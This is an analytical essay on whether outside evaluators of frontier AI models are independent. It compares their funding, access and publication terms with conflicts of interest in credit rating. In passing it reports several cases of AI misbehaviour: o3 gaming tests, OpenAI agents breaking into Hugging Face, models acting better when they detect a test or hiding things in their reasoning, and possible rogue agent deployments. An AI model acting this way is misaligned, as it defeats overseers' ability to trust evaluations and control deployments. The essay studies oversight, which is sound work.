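OpenAI offers compensation to all of its outside assessors, either as direct payment or as help with the cost of using its models, according to *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Some decline, depending on their philosophy. OpenAI also said that no payment depends on the result. If OpenAI keeps to that, its arrangement avoids the crudest feature of the mortgage-rating business, a fee that only a good grade could earn.

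Some organisations refuse funding from AI companies. METR has accepted none, and is funded by donations plus a small amount from a contract to give technical help to the European AI Office. Miles Brundage launched AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, in January 2026 after leaving OpenAI. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI refuses cash from frontier developers and their executives. It took no payment when it tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in summer 2026, in a trial where Google could not see the questions and AVERI could not see the model's inner workings.

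Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress and builds benchmarks, works for a wider range of clients. Its list of past projects includes model evaluations for xAI in 2025, a small pilot for a new benchmark with Anthropic in 2024, and work for METR, the British government and an investment firm.

In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors to work with its internal systems: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. OpenAI cannot be paying all four in cash, because METR's rule bars such payments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work, since it will use its own platform to help monitor and debug training runs, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying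 Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

| Evaluator | Cash from frontier developers | Other things of value from them |
|---|---|---|
| METR | None | Significant free tokens |
| AVERI | None | Credits from six AI companies |
| UK AI Security Institute, CAISI | None; taxpayers fund them | Early access to some models |
| Epoch AI | Projects for xAI and Anthropic | |
| Apollo Research | Past consulting for AI labs; OpenAI's standing offer to assessors | Tools and computing power for its work at OpenAI |
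| Transluce | OpenAI's standing offer to assessors | Access for its work at OpenAI |
| Goodfire | OpenAI's standing offer to assessors | Access for its work at OpenAI; reported interest from OpenAI in buying it |
| Faculty (owned by Accenture) | Direct funding from Anthropic | Accenture's joint business with Anthropic |

The table shows the standing offer OpenAI described in 2025, which an assessor may have declined. An evaluator can also be paid by several sources over time. Apollo Research has tested OpenAI's fine-tuning service before release and advised on part of an AI lab's policy on deceptive models, and the UK AI Security Institute has contracted it to develop tests for deception.

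### Free tokens

Developers measure and bill model use in tokens, which are small pieces of text. METR says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all given it free tokens, which it uses for evaluations, research and engineering. AVERI's credits come from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab.

A developer that supplies free tokens for testing its own model is much like a borrower that opens its accounts to an analyst. An evaluator may have to run the model thousands of times, so access for that purpose isn't a reward for a good result. But METR's staff also use free tokens for general research and engineering, and that use is a subsidy because it saves money METR would otherwise have to raise from donors.

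The subsidy probably puts little pressure on METR. A developer annoyed by a report could cut it off, but METR could buy tokens for released models at the public price or do its engineering with another company's model. With five or six suppliers, losing one would be an inconvenience. An offended bank, by contrast, took away income that the rating agency could not easily replace. Losing access to unreleased models would harm an evaluator much more than having to pay for tokens, because it cannot buy that access elsewhere.

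### Accenture's two relationships with Anthropic

Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture is the clearest case of a developer paying its own evaluator. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026) that Faculty would lead a team of embedded evaluators, who would work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. They would try to make the models misbehave, assess whether the models' aims match what Anthropic intended, and test the safeguards.

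Anthropic said that it would pay for Accenture's work directly because the work was urgent, but that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Until such a system exists, Anthropic plans to use different evaluators under different funding arrangements, as Asianet Newsable reported in *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*. It was also in talks with METR about a role that METR would pay for itself.

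Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic describes the money as funding to build capacity in embedded evaluation, while Accenture describes it more broadly as investment in AI safety, so neither sum should be read as a fee. Even if all of Anthropic's billion went to Accenture, that would be $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion, so by that measure Accenture could afford to lose the evaluation work.

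Accenture has more at stake in its other dealings with Anthropic. Anthropic (2025) had announced nine months earlier that the two companies were forming an Accenture Anthropic Business Group, with a practice built around Claude, Anthropic's family of models. About 30,000 Accenture staff would receive training on Claude. The companies would sell heads of corporate IT departments a joint product centred on the programming tool Claude Code, and develop Claude-based services for banks, hospitals and governments. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture was already the largest user of Claude Code when it became the evaluator.

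Rating agencies also sold other services to issuers. An issuer could pay to learn how a step such as buying a competitor would affect its rating, and critics worried that agencies would rate good customers for these services too generously. Baghai and Becker (2018) found evidence of this in *Non-Rating Revenue and Conflicts of Interest*, using data from India, where regulators made agencies disclose what each client paid them for other work. Agencies gave higher ratings to issuers that bought other services from them, and those issuers defaulted more often than others with the same rating.

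Accenture's position is in one respect worse than that of an agency selling advice, because Accenture helps sell the product it evaluates. A damaging report on Claude could make Accenture's own clients reluctant to buy Claude-based services from it, even if Anthropic took the criticism well and renewed every contract. The closest equivalent in the mortgage market would be an agency that also earned a commission on the securities it rated.

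Accenture also has reasons not to favor Anthropic. It would have to answer to its clients if a Claude-based system failed them, so it has good reason to find the faults that would affect them. It also has other suppliers. Constellation Research's *Anthropic, OpenAI look to Accenture for partner scale* (2025) notes that Accenture announced a similar partnership with OpenAI days before the one with Anthropic. The 30,000 staff to be trained on Claude are less than 4% of Accenture's workforce of about 799,000, and many of them could presumably work with another company's models.

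These reasons are strongest for ordinary commercial faults. A hospital that buys a billing system from Accenture will notice if the system makes mistakes. The hospital is much less likely to notice that the model behind the system could help somebody attack a power grid, and it would have little reason to hold Accenture responsible if someone else used the model to do so.

Mathis and colleagues treat a rater's other income as a reason for honesty, but Accenture's joint business with Anthropic gives it more to lose by honestly failing an Anthropic model. That business might also suffer if Accenture passed a model that then caused a scandal, but a harsh report would hurt it sooner and more certainly.

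### The researchers' letter

On the day of the Accenture announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter calling for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". The letter, quoted in The Straits Times, set three minimum conditions: frontier developers should not own or govern the evaluator, the evaluator should not have other significant business with them, and the evaluator should not accept any payment or other reward that depends on its findings.

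The second condition appears to rule out Accenture, because a joint business group with tens of thousands of trained staff is significant. The first would have ruled out Goodfire if Goodfire had accepted an offer from OpenAI. OpenAI's stated policy on payment satisfies the third, at least for the fee for a particular job.

The conditions allow a developer to pay its evaluator. Even a small firm that got all its income from one developer would meet them if the developer paid a flat fee and bought nothing else. The hypothetical rater would still stand to lose 10 in renewals. The third condition might cover this loss if "other reward" includes the next contract, but a developer can almost always find another reason for not renewing, and nobody could easily show that the report was the cause.

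MINT Research reports that Brundage, when asked how to finance auditing on a large scale, raised the possibility of a rule that "auditees can pay but not select". Under that rule, a developer could not punish an evaluator by switching to another. He was most confident that an evaluator should have an explicit policy on money, because otherwise it might drift towards taking money from the companies it audits and lowering its standards, as he thinks happened in financial auditing.

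Large consultancies have the staff to put teams inside several developers at once, but companies also hire them to install AI, so many will have commercial ties like Accenture's. Applying the second condition strictly would therefore leave the work to small specialist organisations and governments. The specialist organisations have no Claude practice to protect, but a single developer's contract could easily be a large part of their budget.

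### Where a fee could bend an AI evaluation

Even where a developer does pay, it buys something different from what a mortgage bank bought. The bank needed the grade because it could not sell the top tranche without one. A developer has so far been able to release a model without anyone's approval. Much of what it pays for is a search for faults that it can fix before release, and for that a lenient tester is a waste of money. Pressure on the evaluator begins when the findings are about to become public. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, in The Indian Express, reports that Anthropic has said it reserves the right to approve reports by evaluator firms that are new to it, so a paying client may also have a say over the text.

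Developers' interest in finding faults does not extend to all faults. In a July 2026 essay summarised by MINT Research, Apollo Research argues that outsiders should inspect how a model behaves during training, since signs of scheming might appear then and disappear before the final version. It doubts that developers would pay for such inspections as a form of debugging. Developers already look for the failures their own engineers understand best, and they have the least reason to examine those that need an outsider. A fee can therefore narrow what evaluators look at even if nobody softens a finding, and an evaluator could report truthfully on everything in its contract but still miss the main danger.

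This kind of bias would be hard to detect with the methods that worked for bonds. Jiang and colleagues could compare two agencies because both had graded the same bond on nearly the same scale. AI evaluators have no common scale, and the four assessors in OpenAI's pilot have largely different questions. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes Apollo as looking for models that covertly work against their developers, METR as studying OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce as looking for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. If one assessor reported more problems than the others, the difference might come from its question rather than its payment.

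Most of the fee mechanism does not apply to METR and AVERI, because they have no fee to lose and tokens are a small, replaceable benefit. Any bias in their judgement is more likely to come from donors, staff ties or a need for access. The government institutes have no fee to lose either, but they depend on ministers and legislators for their budgets.

The conflict of interest in issuer-paid credit ratings applies in part to specialist firms that take payment from developers, as Apollo would if it accepted OpenAI's offer. A flat fee removes the incentive to pass a particular model, but the developer still decides whether to hire the firm again. For Epoch AI, the strength of the conflict would depend on how much of its income comes from developers, and its client list suggests that it has other customers to rely on.

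The rating agencies' conflict of interest carries over most fully to Faculty, though the fee is the smaller part of the problem. An evaluator that got 0.3% of its revenue from Anthropic would have little to fear from losing the contract, and rating agencies coped with corporate clients of about that size for decades. But Accenture's joint business with Anthropic gives it a larger interest in a good result than the fee alone would, and that interest would remain if pooled or public money replaced Anthropic's payments.

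Anthropic's plan to use evaluators with different sources of money could eventually produce some evidence on whether payment affects results. If Faculty, with Anthropic's money, and METR, with its own, examined the same model and the same claims, readers could compare their reports much as Jiang and colleagues compared S&P with Moody's. One pair of reports would prove very little, because the teams would also differ in skill and method. A consistent difference over many models, in which the paid evaluator was more favourable mainly on the questions that mattered most to Anthropic's sales, would be stronger evidence that payment had an effect.

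## Does being a nonprofit make an evaluator independent?

The US Department of Justice sued S&P in 2013, alleging that "concerns about market share, revenues and profits" had driven the agency to inflate its ratings (Lucas 2023, *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*). S&P, Moody's and Fitch all earned profits for their owners. METR and Transluce are nonprofits, so they have no shareholders who get richer when they please a developer. Economists have a standard argument that people can trust nonprofits more, but it addresses only some of the motives an AI evaluator might have.

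### Why a ban on sharing out profits might help

A nonprofit can run a surplus and pay its staff well, but it can't hand the surplus to the people who run it. Henry Hansmann, a legal scholar, called this the nondistribution constraint in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980). He argued that it is most useful when buyers cannot judge what they are paying for. For example, someone who pays a relief organisation to feed strangers abroad never sees whether the food arrives. The owner of a for-profit relief firm could deliver half the food and keep the difference. A charity's managers couldn't legally keep that money, so they have less reason to deliver less food.

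The reader of an AI safety report can't see the tests that the evaluator decided to skip. He is in much the same position as Hansmann's donor, who may never find out what his money paid for, whereas Klein and Leffler's hamburger buyers can judge the quality after one bite.

Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer turned the argument into a model in *Not-for-Profit Entrepreneurs* (2001). An entrepreneur promises a level of quality that no court can enforce, then decides how much of it to deliver. Cutting quality saves money but brings a personal loss, such as guilt or lower standing among colleagues, worth b for each unit cut. An owner keeps every dollar saved, so he makes any cut that saves more than b per unit. The head of a nonprofit can take the savings only as perks, such as a nicer office or shorter hours, and a dollar of perks is worth only a fraction k of a dollar in cash. She therefore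 makes a cut only if it saves more than b ÷ k per unit.

Suppose that dropping a week of tests would feel as bad as losing $10,000 of their own money to both the owner of a for-profit evaluator and the head of a nonprofit one. The owner would drop the tests to save $11,000. If k is 0.5, the nonprofit's head values each dollar saved at 50 cents, and would drop them only if the saving exceeded $20,000. Customers and donors who understand this should be willing to pay a nonprofit more, so even a selfish entrepreneur may choose to found one.

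The effect depends on cheating carrying some nonfinancial penalty, such as shame. If the gain and the penalty in the inequality for an honest rater were both in cash, they would shrink by the same fraction k, and the comparison would not change. The unpaid evaluator in the earlier example needed shame worth 1.4 to stay honest. If its gain of 5 and its expected penalty of 3.6 were both cash and k were 0.5, they would become 2.5 and 1.8, and shame worth 0.7 would be enough.

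An evaluator that refuses fees still gains access to models by passing one that should fail, and a ban on distributing profits doesn't make that access less valuable. A director who can't take a share of the profits still benefits from seeing a model before its release. Nonprofit status therefore weakens the financial motive that the Department of Justice blamed at S&P, but not the desire for access, which is the motive most likely to affect METR.

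Salaries are another limit. In an early appeal for donations, METR explained that it must compete with developers' pay to hire people who might otherwise work for them. That is a good reason to pay well, but high pay also means staff can benefit personally as the organisation grows, which moves k closer to 1.

### METR's donors

METR names many of its donors on its website. Its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. Other donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, people from the trading firm Jane Street, and Longview Philanthropy, which pools gifts from several donors. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests models itself, has also given money.

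METR's rules on gifts have become stricter. In its early appeal, METR said it was open to donations from developers' employees, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. It listed this policy among the conflicting incentives it was "definitely not immune" from. METR now refuses any donation made by, or at the direction of, an employee of a frontier AI company, and repeats the ban on *Why donate?*, its donation page.

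METR promises to reduce other conflicts of interest where possible and to disclose in the relevant report whatever remains. Disclosure lets a careful reader discount a finding, but the reader has to guess by how much, and anyone who sees only the headline won't discount it at all.

In August 2026, METR announced that it had received commitments of about $71 million over the previous six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024 (CNBC, 2026). The figures are not quite comparable because donors may pay out a commitment over several years. Still, METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, so the new commitments come to more than $1.4 million per person. It can afford to refuse fees, and it took none from OpenAI for investigating how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Vals AI, the for-profit evaluator, announced a $40 million funding round the same month, but unlike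 METR's donors, its investors will eventually want a return.

Having many donors protects METR only if they would not all leave for the same reason, just as pooling mortgages reduces risk only if the loans would not all default together. Pew and Packard give to many causes and probably wouldn't mind if METR found that AI was less dangerous than it had feared. But some of METR's other funders have links to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people regard advanced AI as a threat to humanity, and such a finding might make them all lose interest at once.

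### The criticism of METR's ties to Anthropic

The Straits Times reported that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replied that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. That addresses direct payment, but Sacks objected to a broader set of ties. The ban on gifts from employees goes further than the reply, though it doesn't mention investors or former employees.

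Kevin Bass, a Substack writer, made a more elaborate accusation in September 2026. According to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted*, he claimed that Anthropic shares held by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, help fund Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, two philanthropic bodies that support METR. Protos did not check the claim. Moskovitz answered that the shares were "entirely in our foundation — no personal benefit", and the head of Coefficient Giving wrote that the shares had not literally gone to his organisation. METR names neither body among the donors on its website, though it notes that there are many others.

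Moskovitz's reply is essentially Hansmann's argument, since he can't spend the foundation's money on himself. But a foundation can still want more money to give away, so a donor with a stake in Anthropic would have a financial reason to dislike harsh reports on the company. Forbes put the upper limit of the donated stake at 0.8% of Anthropic, which would be worth about $7.7 billion at the company's May 2026 valuation. If a damaging report cut that valuation by 1%, the foundation would lose about $77 million on a stake that size, more than METR raised in six months.

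That would bias METR only if the donor supplied a large part of its budget and METR's staff wrote with the donor's shares in mind. Protos's account does not establish either. The claim still identifies a gap in the rules, because METR's published ban would not stop a donor with a large stake in a developer from giving.

### Staff, friends and shares

Some of METR's employees used to work for Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind (El Destape, *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic*). METR's founder and chief executive, Beth Barnes, worked at DeepMind and OpenAI. METR began as a team at the Alignment Research Center, led by the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano, and became independent in 2023.

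An evaluator that hired nobody from AI developers would have trouble understanding the models it tested. Former employees know where the weak points are likely to be, and some of them left because they thought the company was careless. Others still have friends there or might like to go back. A researcher who hopes for a job at a developer may soften a criticism, but may also sharpen it, because developers hire people who are good at finding faults in their models.

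Daily contact probably has a more reliable effect. Lucas, who worked at Moody's for many years, writes that rating analysts met far more corporate finance chiefs and bankers than investors. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They need this to do the work properly, but it also means they will see the people they are judging every day and rarely meet the people a wrong judgment would harm.

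Shares are a simpler problem. Someone who leaves a developer may keep stock in it, and a ban on donations does not prevent this. If a reviewer held $2 million of stock, a report that lowered its value by 5% would cost her $100,000. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate. Apollo Research excludes anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it. METR's public commitment is looser because it allows for conflicts that METR discloses but cannot remove.

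### Transluce and Apollo

Transluce has an Independence and Transparency Policy, and it published the conditions of its first embedded assessment, at OpenAI, before the work began. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* (November 2026), Transluce says that neither it nor its staff will take payment for the six-week project, although OpenAI had offered to pay its assessors. OpenAI will cover the cost of computing and provide devices and a place to work.

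OpenAI must approve the Transluce employees who take part, and it can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The conflict check could properly exclude someone who owns shares in a rival, but OpenAI, as the company under review, could also use it to exclude a known critic. Transluce protects itself mostly through openness. It will report what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and document its working conditions using a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum.

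Apollo, by contrast, argues that evaluators should be fairly paid, as they are in established industries, and it generally asks the organisations it works for to pay the market rate. It accepts no payment that depends on the result and no separate grants or investments from companies it expects to evaluate. Apollo therefore has customers it might not want to upset, but it has less need than METR to persuade donors that AI is dangerous.

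### Leniency or alarm?

A nonprofit evaluator could be too lenient to keep its access, or exaggerate risks to attract donations. It could also do both, by warning that AI in general is becoming dangerous while going easy on the company that gave it access. This bias would be most worth checking for in METR's evaluations of Anthropic, because Anthropic has given METR the most access.

METR's published reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are the best evidence on leniency, and they do not look lenient. Developers often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers, but if they train that reasoning too hard, the model may learn to hide things in it. Anthropic had first indicated that it did a negligible amount of training on Claude Opus 4's reasoning. When METR (2025) asked for details in its first review, Anthropic looked again, found that the amount might not have been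 negligible, and revised parts of its report.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, reached a more favourable conclusion. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of the model helping to cause a catastrophe through its own misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible", but it also identified weaknesses in Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic had relied on a survey in which none of 16 employees thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR pointed out that five of them had originally said this was likely or already possible, and had changed their answers only after Anthropic followed up with them. It worried that the follow-up might have pressured them.

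Two months later, METR was harsher about Anthropic's case on the risks of automating AI research. "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion," METR (2026) wrote, citing the small sample and the wording of another staff survey. Even so, by October Anthropic had given METR the broadest access of any of its evaluators.

METR showed Anthropic a draft of its Opus 4.6 review, Anthropic revised its own report, and METR then dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. The review may have worked as intended, or METR may have yielded to Anthropic. METR listed the removed objections in an appendix, so readers can compare them with the revised report and decide. Rating agencies' negotiations with banks left no comparable public record.

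Anthropic also had the right to veto that review, so published reviews could be a biased sample. The veto seems unlikely to have mattered much here, because Anthropic allowed METR to say publicly that a review was under way, and people would have noticed if it had never appeared. The several developers covered by METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had no right of approval over it, but METR says it did not design the exercise to provide robust accountability.

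The evidence that relying on donations pushes an evaluator toward alarm is mostly circumstantial. METR's donations have grown very quickly while public worry about AI has also grown. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which describes what donors' support has made possible, says that AI agents inside the big developers plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR expects more robust ones to become substantially more plausible in the coming months. If that forecast is right, METR needs more money, so the forecast happens to suit its interests.

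But the same document also reports that the agents could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active investigation, and that METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents took egregious steps to gain long-term power. METR's donation page lists a randomised trial among its achievements. The trial found that experienced programmers overestimate how much AI tools help them, and an organisation trying to make AI look as powerful as possible would probably not advertise that result.

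These cases are evidence against crude bias in either direction, although they come from one organisation that knows people are watching it. Donors may have more influence over which questions METR asks than over what it finds. It studies loss of control because that is its mission, and people give to it because they share the concern. An honest evaluator funded this way could study rogue agents thoroughly while nobody funds equally careful work on some other danger.

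### What happened to S&P's ratings when the fees stopped

An evaluator can also be wrong without favouring anyone. Credit ratings offer an unusual test of whether removing the fee is enough to make a rater accurate, because the business of rating new subprime securities disappeared so quickly. Banks issued $509 billion of subprime bonds in 2006 and $27 billion in the second half of 2007. After that they issued only two small deals, in January and October 2008. CDOs built from subprime bonds disappeared just as quickly.

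Lucas studied S&P's ratings from July 2007 to June 2009. S&P could no longer win new subprime business by rating generously, and the public was watching its ratings closely, so it had strong reason to correct them. For bonds in the ABX indices, which investors used to bet on subprime mortgages, he compared S&P's grades with the losses that analysts at the bank UBS predicted. He started in April 2008 to give S&P time to react. By then house prices had fallen 15% in 15 months.

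| | April 2008 | July 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| UBS's prediction | 292 of 400 bonds would lose some principal | 257 of 480 bonds would lose all principal |
| Of those, S&P still rated investment grade | 96 (33%) | 39 (15%) |
| Of those, S&P rated CC | 29 (10%) | 36 (14%) |

Lucas thinks CC, near the bottom of the scale, is the only suitable grade for a bond that is bound to default. In April, 24 of the bonds that UBS expected to lose money were still rated triple-A. All 257 bonds in the July prediction eventually lost everything. S&P was also slow to downgrade Ambac, which had insured subprime CDOs. UBS estimated in November 2007 that Ambac would lose $4 billion on them, and S&P took another 20 months to downgrade it to junk. Fitch was the most accurate agency in this period, but Lucas finds its ratings too high as well.

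Lucas was an analyst at UBS until 2008, and some of the forecasts he compares with S&P's come from his own research. But the outcomes supported those forecasts, and in early 2009 S&P was also more optimistic about subprime losses than JP Morgan, Barclays and Citigroup had been a few months earlier.

He concludes that S&P's analysts lacked the skill. For decades, issuers had paid for ratings and regulations had required investors to use them, so S&P could make money without being good at judging credit, and over time it lost that ability. Removing the fee in 2007 could not restore it.

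Lucas also doubts that S&P kept its grades high because it feared that banks would take their other business elsewhere. Most of S&P's other customers were companies whose finance chiefs didn't care how it rated subprime bonds, and a bank that boycotted S&P would have had one fewer agency to shop among. The banks had also given up on subprime by then, and their own analysts were publishing much more pessimistic forecasts than S&P's.

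Lucas makes a fairly strong case against the boycott theory, but he goes too far when he says that only a lack of skill can explain the ratings. Analysts may have been reluctant to admit that they had been wrong. Every downgrade showed investors that the original grade had been a mistake, and it could also help anyone who wanted to sue. Lucas assumes that S&P would downgrade quickly because that was the only way to save some of its reputation, but people who have made a serious mistake often wait and hope instead. S&P had downgraded 219 of the 400 index bonds by April 2008, mostly not far enough. That is consistent with admitting the mistake a little at a time, but also with analysts who kept underestimating how bad things were.

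Habit could have slowed S&P too. Lucas himself complains that analysts feel obliged to announce a negative outlook before they change a rating. Workload is a weaker explanation, because his comparison covers a few hundred closely watched bonds that S&P could have reviewed first.

The study shows that removing a fee may not be enough to make a rater accurate, but it can't show how a rater that had never taken fees would have behaved. METR has never depended on fees, so it couldn't have lost its skills in the same way. It could have a milder version of the problem if its donors can't tell good work from bad, because they would then fund it either way. Lucas would require agencies to earn at least half their revenue by selling credit research to investors, who would stop buying if the research was poor. An AI evaluator has no obvious equivalent, because the public that relies on its reports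 doesn't buy them.

Reluctance to admit error carries over more directly, and nonprofit status does little to reduce it. Suppose an evaluator has called a developer's models low-risk four times, then finds on the fifth review that its method had been missing something. It would have no fee to lose by saying so, but its donors support it because they trust its judgement, and it would lose some of that trust. METR has made such a reversal a little easier for itself by publishing its doubts along with its verdicts. In the Opus 4.6 review, it warned that the model might behave better when it recognises a test, and that Anthropic had little evidence of the limits of what the model could do. If either problem turned out to have caused a mistake, METR could point to a weakness it had already described, whereas an analyst who had signed a triple-A rating could not.

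## What can a few large clients do to a rater they dislike?

Lucas doubts that S&P kept its subprime grades high after 2007 to please the banks, partly because the banks had given up on subprime by then. The banks had much more to threaten an agency with during the boom. Corporate clients had less power, because thousands of companies need ratings for their bonds and none supplied more than 1% of an agency's revenue. Moody's could give a steelmaker a grade the company hated and lose the account with little effect on its revenue.

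Mortgage securities came from far fewer sellers. In 2008, the staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission published a *Summary Report* on their examination of the three big agencies. Twelve banks had arranged 80% of a sample of 642 subprime deals, and 11 banks had arranged 92% of a sample of 368 CDOs. White points out that a bank that disliked one grade could threaten to take all its other deals elsewhere, which was a larger threat than any steelmaker could make.

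### Did the biggest clients get better grades?

He, Qian and Strahan (2012), in *Are All Ratings Created Equal?*, compared mortgage securities from large issuers with similar ones from small issuers that had the same grade. Among securities sold in the boom years of 2004 to 2006, the large issuers' tranches, both triple-A and lower, paid more interest from the start, and their prices later fell further. If the agencies had treated all issuers alike, interest and price declines should have been about the same for both groups. Investors seem to have suspected at the time that a large issuer's triple-A was worth less than a small issuer's.

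Large issuers may also have differed in ways the study could not measure, for example by buying worse loans that the agencies honestly misjudged. Efing and Hau (2015) deal with much of this problem in *Structured Debt Ratings*, which covers more than 6,500 ratings by Moody's, S&P and Fitch. They converted the grades of all the tranches in a deal into the average interest rate premium those grades implied. They then tested whether this premium was lower, meaning the grades were better, when the issuer gave more of its business to the agency that assigned them.

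Because one bank might send most of its deals to Moody's and few to Fitch, researchers could control for anything fixed about the bank itself. Agencies still gave better ratings to the issuers that brought them more business. The difference was larger for the most complex deals and during the boom.

Causation could also run the other way, with banks sending more deals to the agency that already rated them generously. That would be just as bad for investors, but it wouldn't require any banker to threaten an agency.

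### Picking the better of two honest ratings

Rating shopping can inflate grades even if every agency is honest. Suppose a pool of mortgages can really support 80% triple-A debt. Two agencies each estimate that share, and each is equally likely to be e percentage points too high or e points too low, independently of the other. The bank sees both estimates and uses the higher one. Both are too low only a quarter of the time, so the average published figure is

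80 + ¾e − ¼e = 80 + e/2

If the pool is simple and e is 1, shopping adds half a point on average. If the pool is complicated and e is 6, it adds 3 points, or $30 million of extra triple-A debt in a $1 billion deal. If a second opinion costs the bank as much as one point is worth, the bank will shop only when the pool is complicated. For that pool, a third agency would raise the average inflation to 4.5 points.

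Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) model this formally in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*. In their model, agencies' estimates of simple assets are so similar that issuers have little reason to shop, but issuers start shopping once assets become complex enough. The published ratings are then biased even though each agency's own estimates are not, and adding more agencies makes the bias worse. The result depends on investors failing to allow for the ratings they never see. An investor who knew about the other estimate could subtract the 3 points and lose nothing. Skreta and Veldkamp also consider having investors commission the ratings, which reduces the bias but might leave nobody willing to pay for the information.

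Two honest AI evaluators could easily disagree more than two mortgage analysts did, because evaluators have no agreed method and often study behaviour that a model shows only sometimes. A developer therefore has plenty of room to be selective about which evaluators it hires, which questions they study and which results it emphasises.

In answer to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, OpenAI named the US and British government institutes, METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Pattern Labs as outside testers. It said it reported their findings "where possible and relevant". A company could use that phrase to justify leaving out a bad result, but OpenAI has allowed unflattering findings to be published. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR reported that OpenAI's o3 model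 tended to manipulate tests in its own favour, and that METR had relatively little time to test it compared with an earlier model. OpenAI denied compromising on safety.

Secretly shopping for a favorable rating is also harder for AI developers than it was for banks. An agency that lost a mortgage deal rarely told investors what grade it would have given. An AI evaluator that tests a model usually wants to publish something about it, and reporters notice when it publishes nothing.

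### How many developers can an evaluator work for?

An evaluator of frontier models has seven possible American clients: Microsoft, xAI and the five companies that give METR free tokens. China has several more strong developers, but a British or American evaluator can't count on being invited to test their models.

| Market | Possible clients | Share of the work an average large client brings |
|---|---|---|
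| Corporate bond ratings | Thousands | Less than 1% |
| Subprime mortgage ratings | 12 banks with 80% of deals | About 7% |
| Frontier AI evaluation | Five to seven developers | 14% to 20%, if they all give equal work |

By this rough count, an AI evaluator depends on each client two or three times as much as a rating agency depended on a large mortgage bank. The real dependence is probably greater, since Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have gone furthest in letting outsiders work inside the company. An evaluator that wants to work that way has few other clients to choose from.

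An AI developer has more choice of evaluators than a bank had of rating agencies. There were only three big agencies, and investors often wanted ratings from two, so a bank could rarely do without more than one. OpenAI listed five outside testers in 2025 and chose four assessors for its 2026 pilot, two of which were not on the 2025 list. CNBC quotes Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, asking whether an auditor's business would "dry up" after a report that looks unfavourable.

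METR takes no fees, so the equivalent risk is losing access to models. A rating agency that lost a bank's fees could still rate other issuers' bonds, and it could rate many corporate bonds uninvited by using published accounts. An evaluator can't test an unreleased model without access to it.

A developer can also use access against an evaluator without refusing it outright. It can limit the number of days or models, reject a particular evaluator's staff, or hold up a report. Mother Jones reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the three outside investigators at first had two days on site. OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered significantly less reliable than human researchers.

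Control over publication can be routine. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the post because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. Lawyers might well need to check for trade secrets, but it is harder to see why a communications team would, unless the company also cares how the findings sound.

OpenAI set out its general rules for safety assessors in September 2026, as reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). The developer gets time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them, and it may ask for redactions. Security researchers often accept a similar delay so that attackers can't use a flaw before the company repairs it. But nobody could exploit a weak safety argument in the same way, so delaying that finding might mainly help the company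 get past a release or a vote in a legislature.

### The terms of OpenAI's pilot

In November 2026 OpenAI announced the first phase of its embedded assessments. It agreed on terms separately with each assessor, and Apollo and Transluce have published their terms in the most detail.

| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
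| Subject | Whether models try to subvert the systems that control them | Whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating for rewards |
| Employees it may interview | Those OpenAI authorises; Apollo can suggest names | Researchers OpenAI has approved in advance |
| Requests for more material | OpenAI may refuse on technical, security or intellectual property grounds | OpenAI decides |
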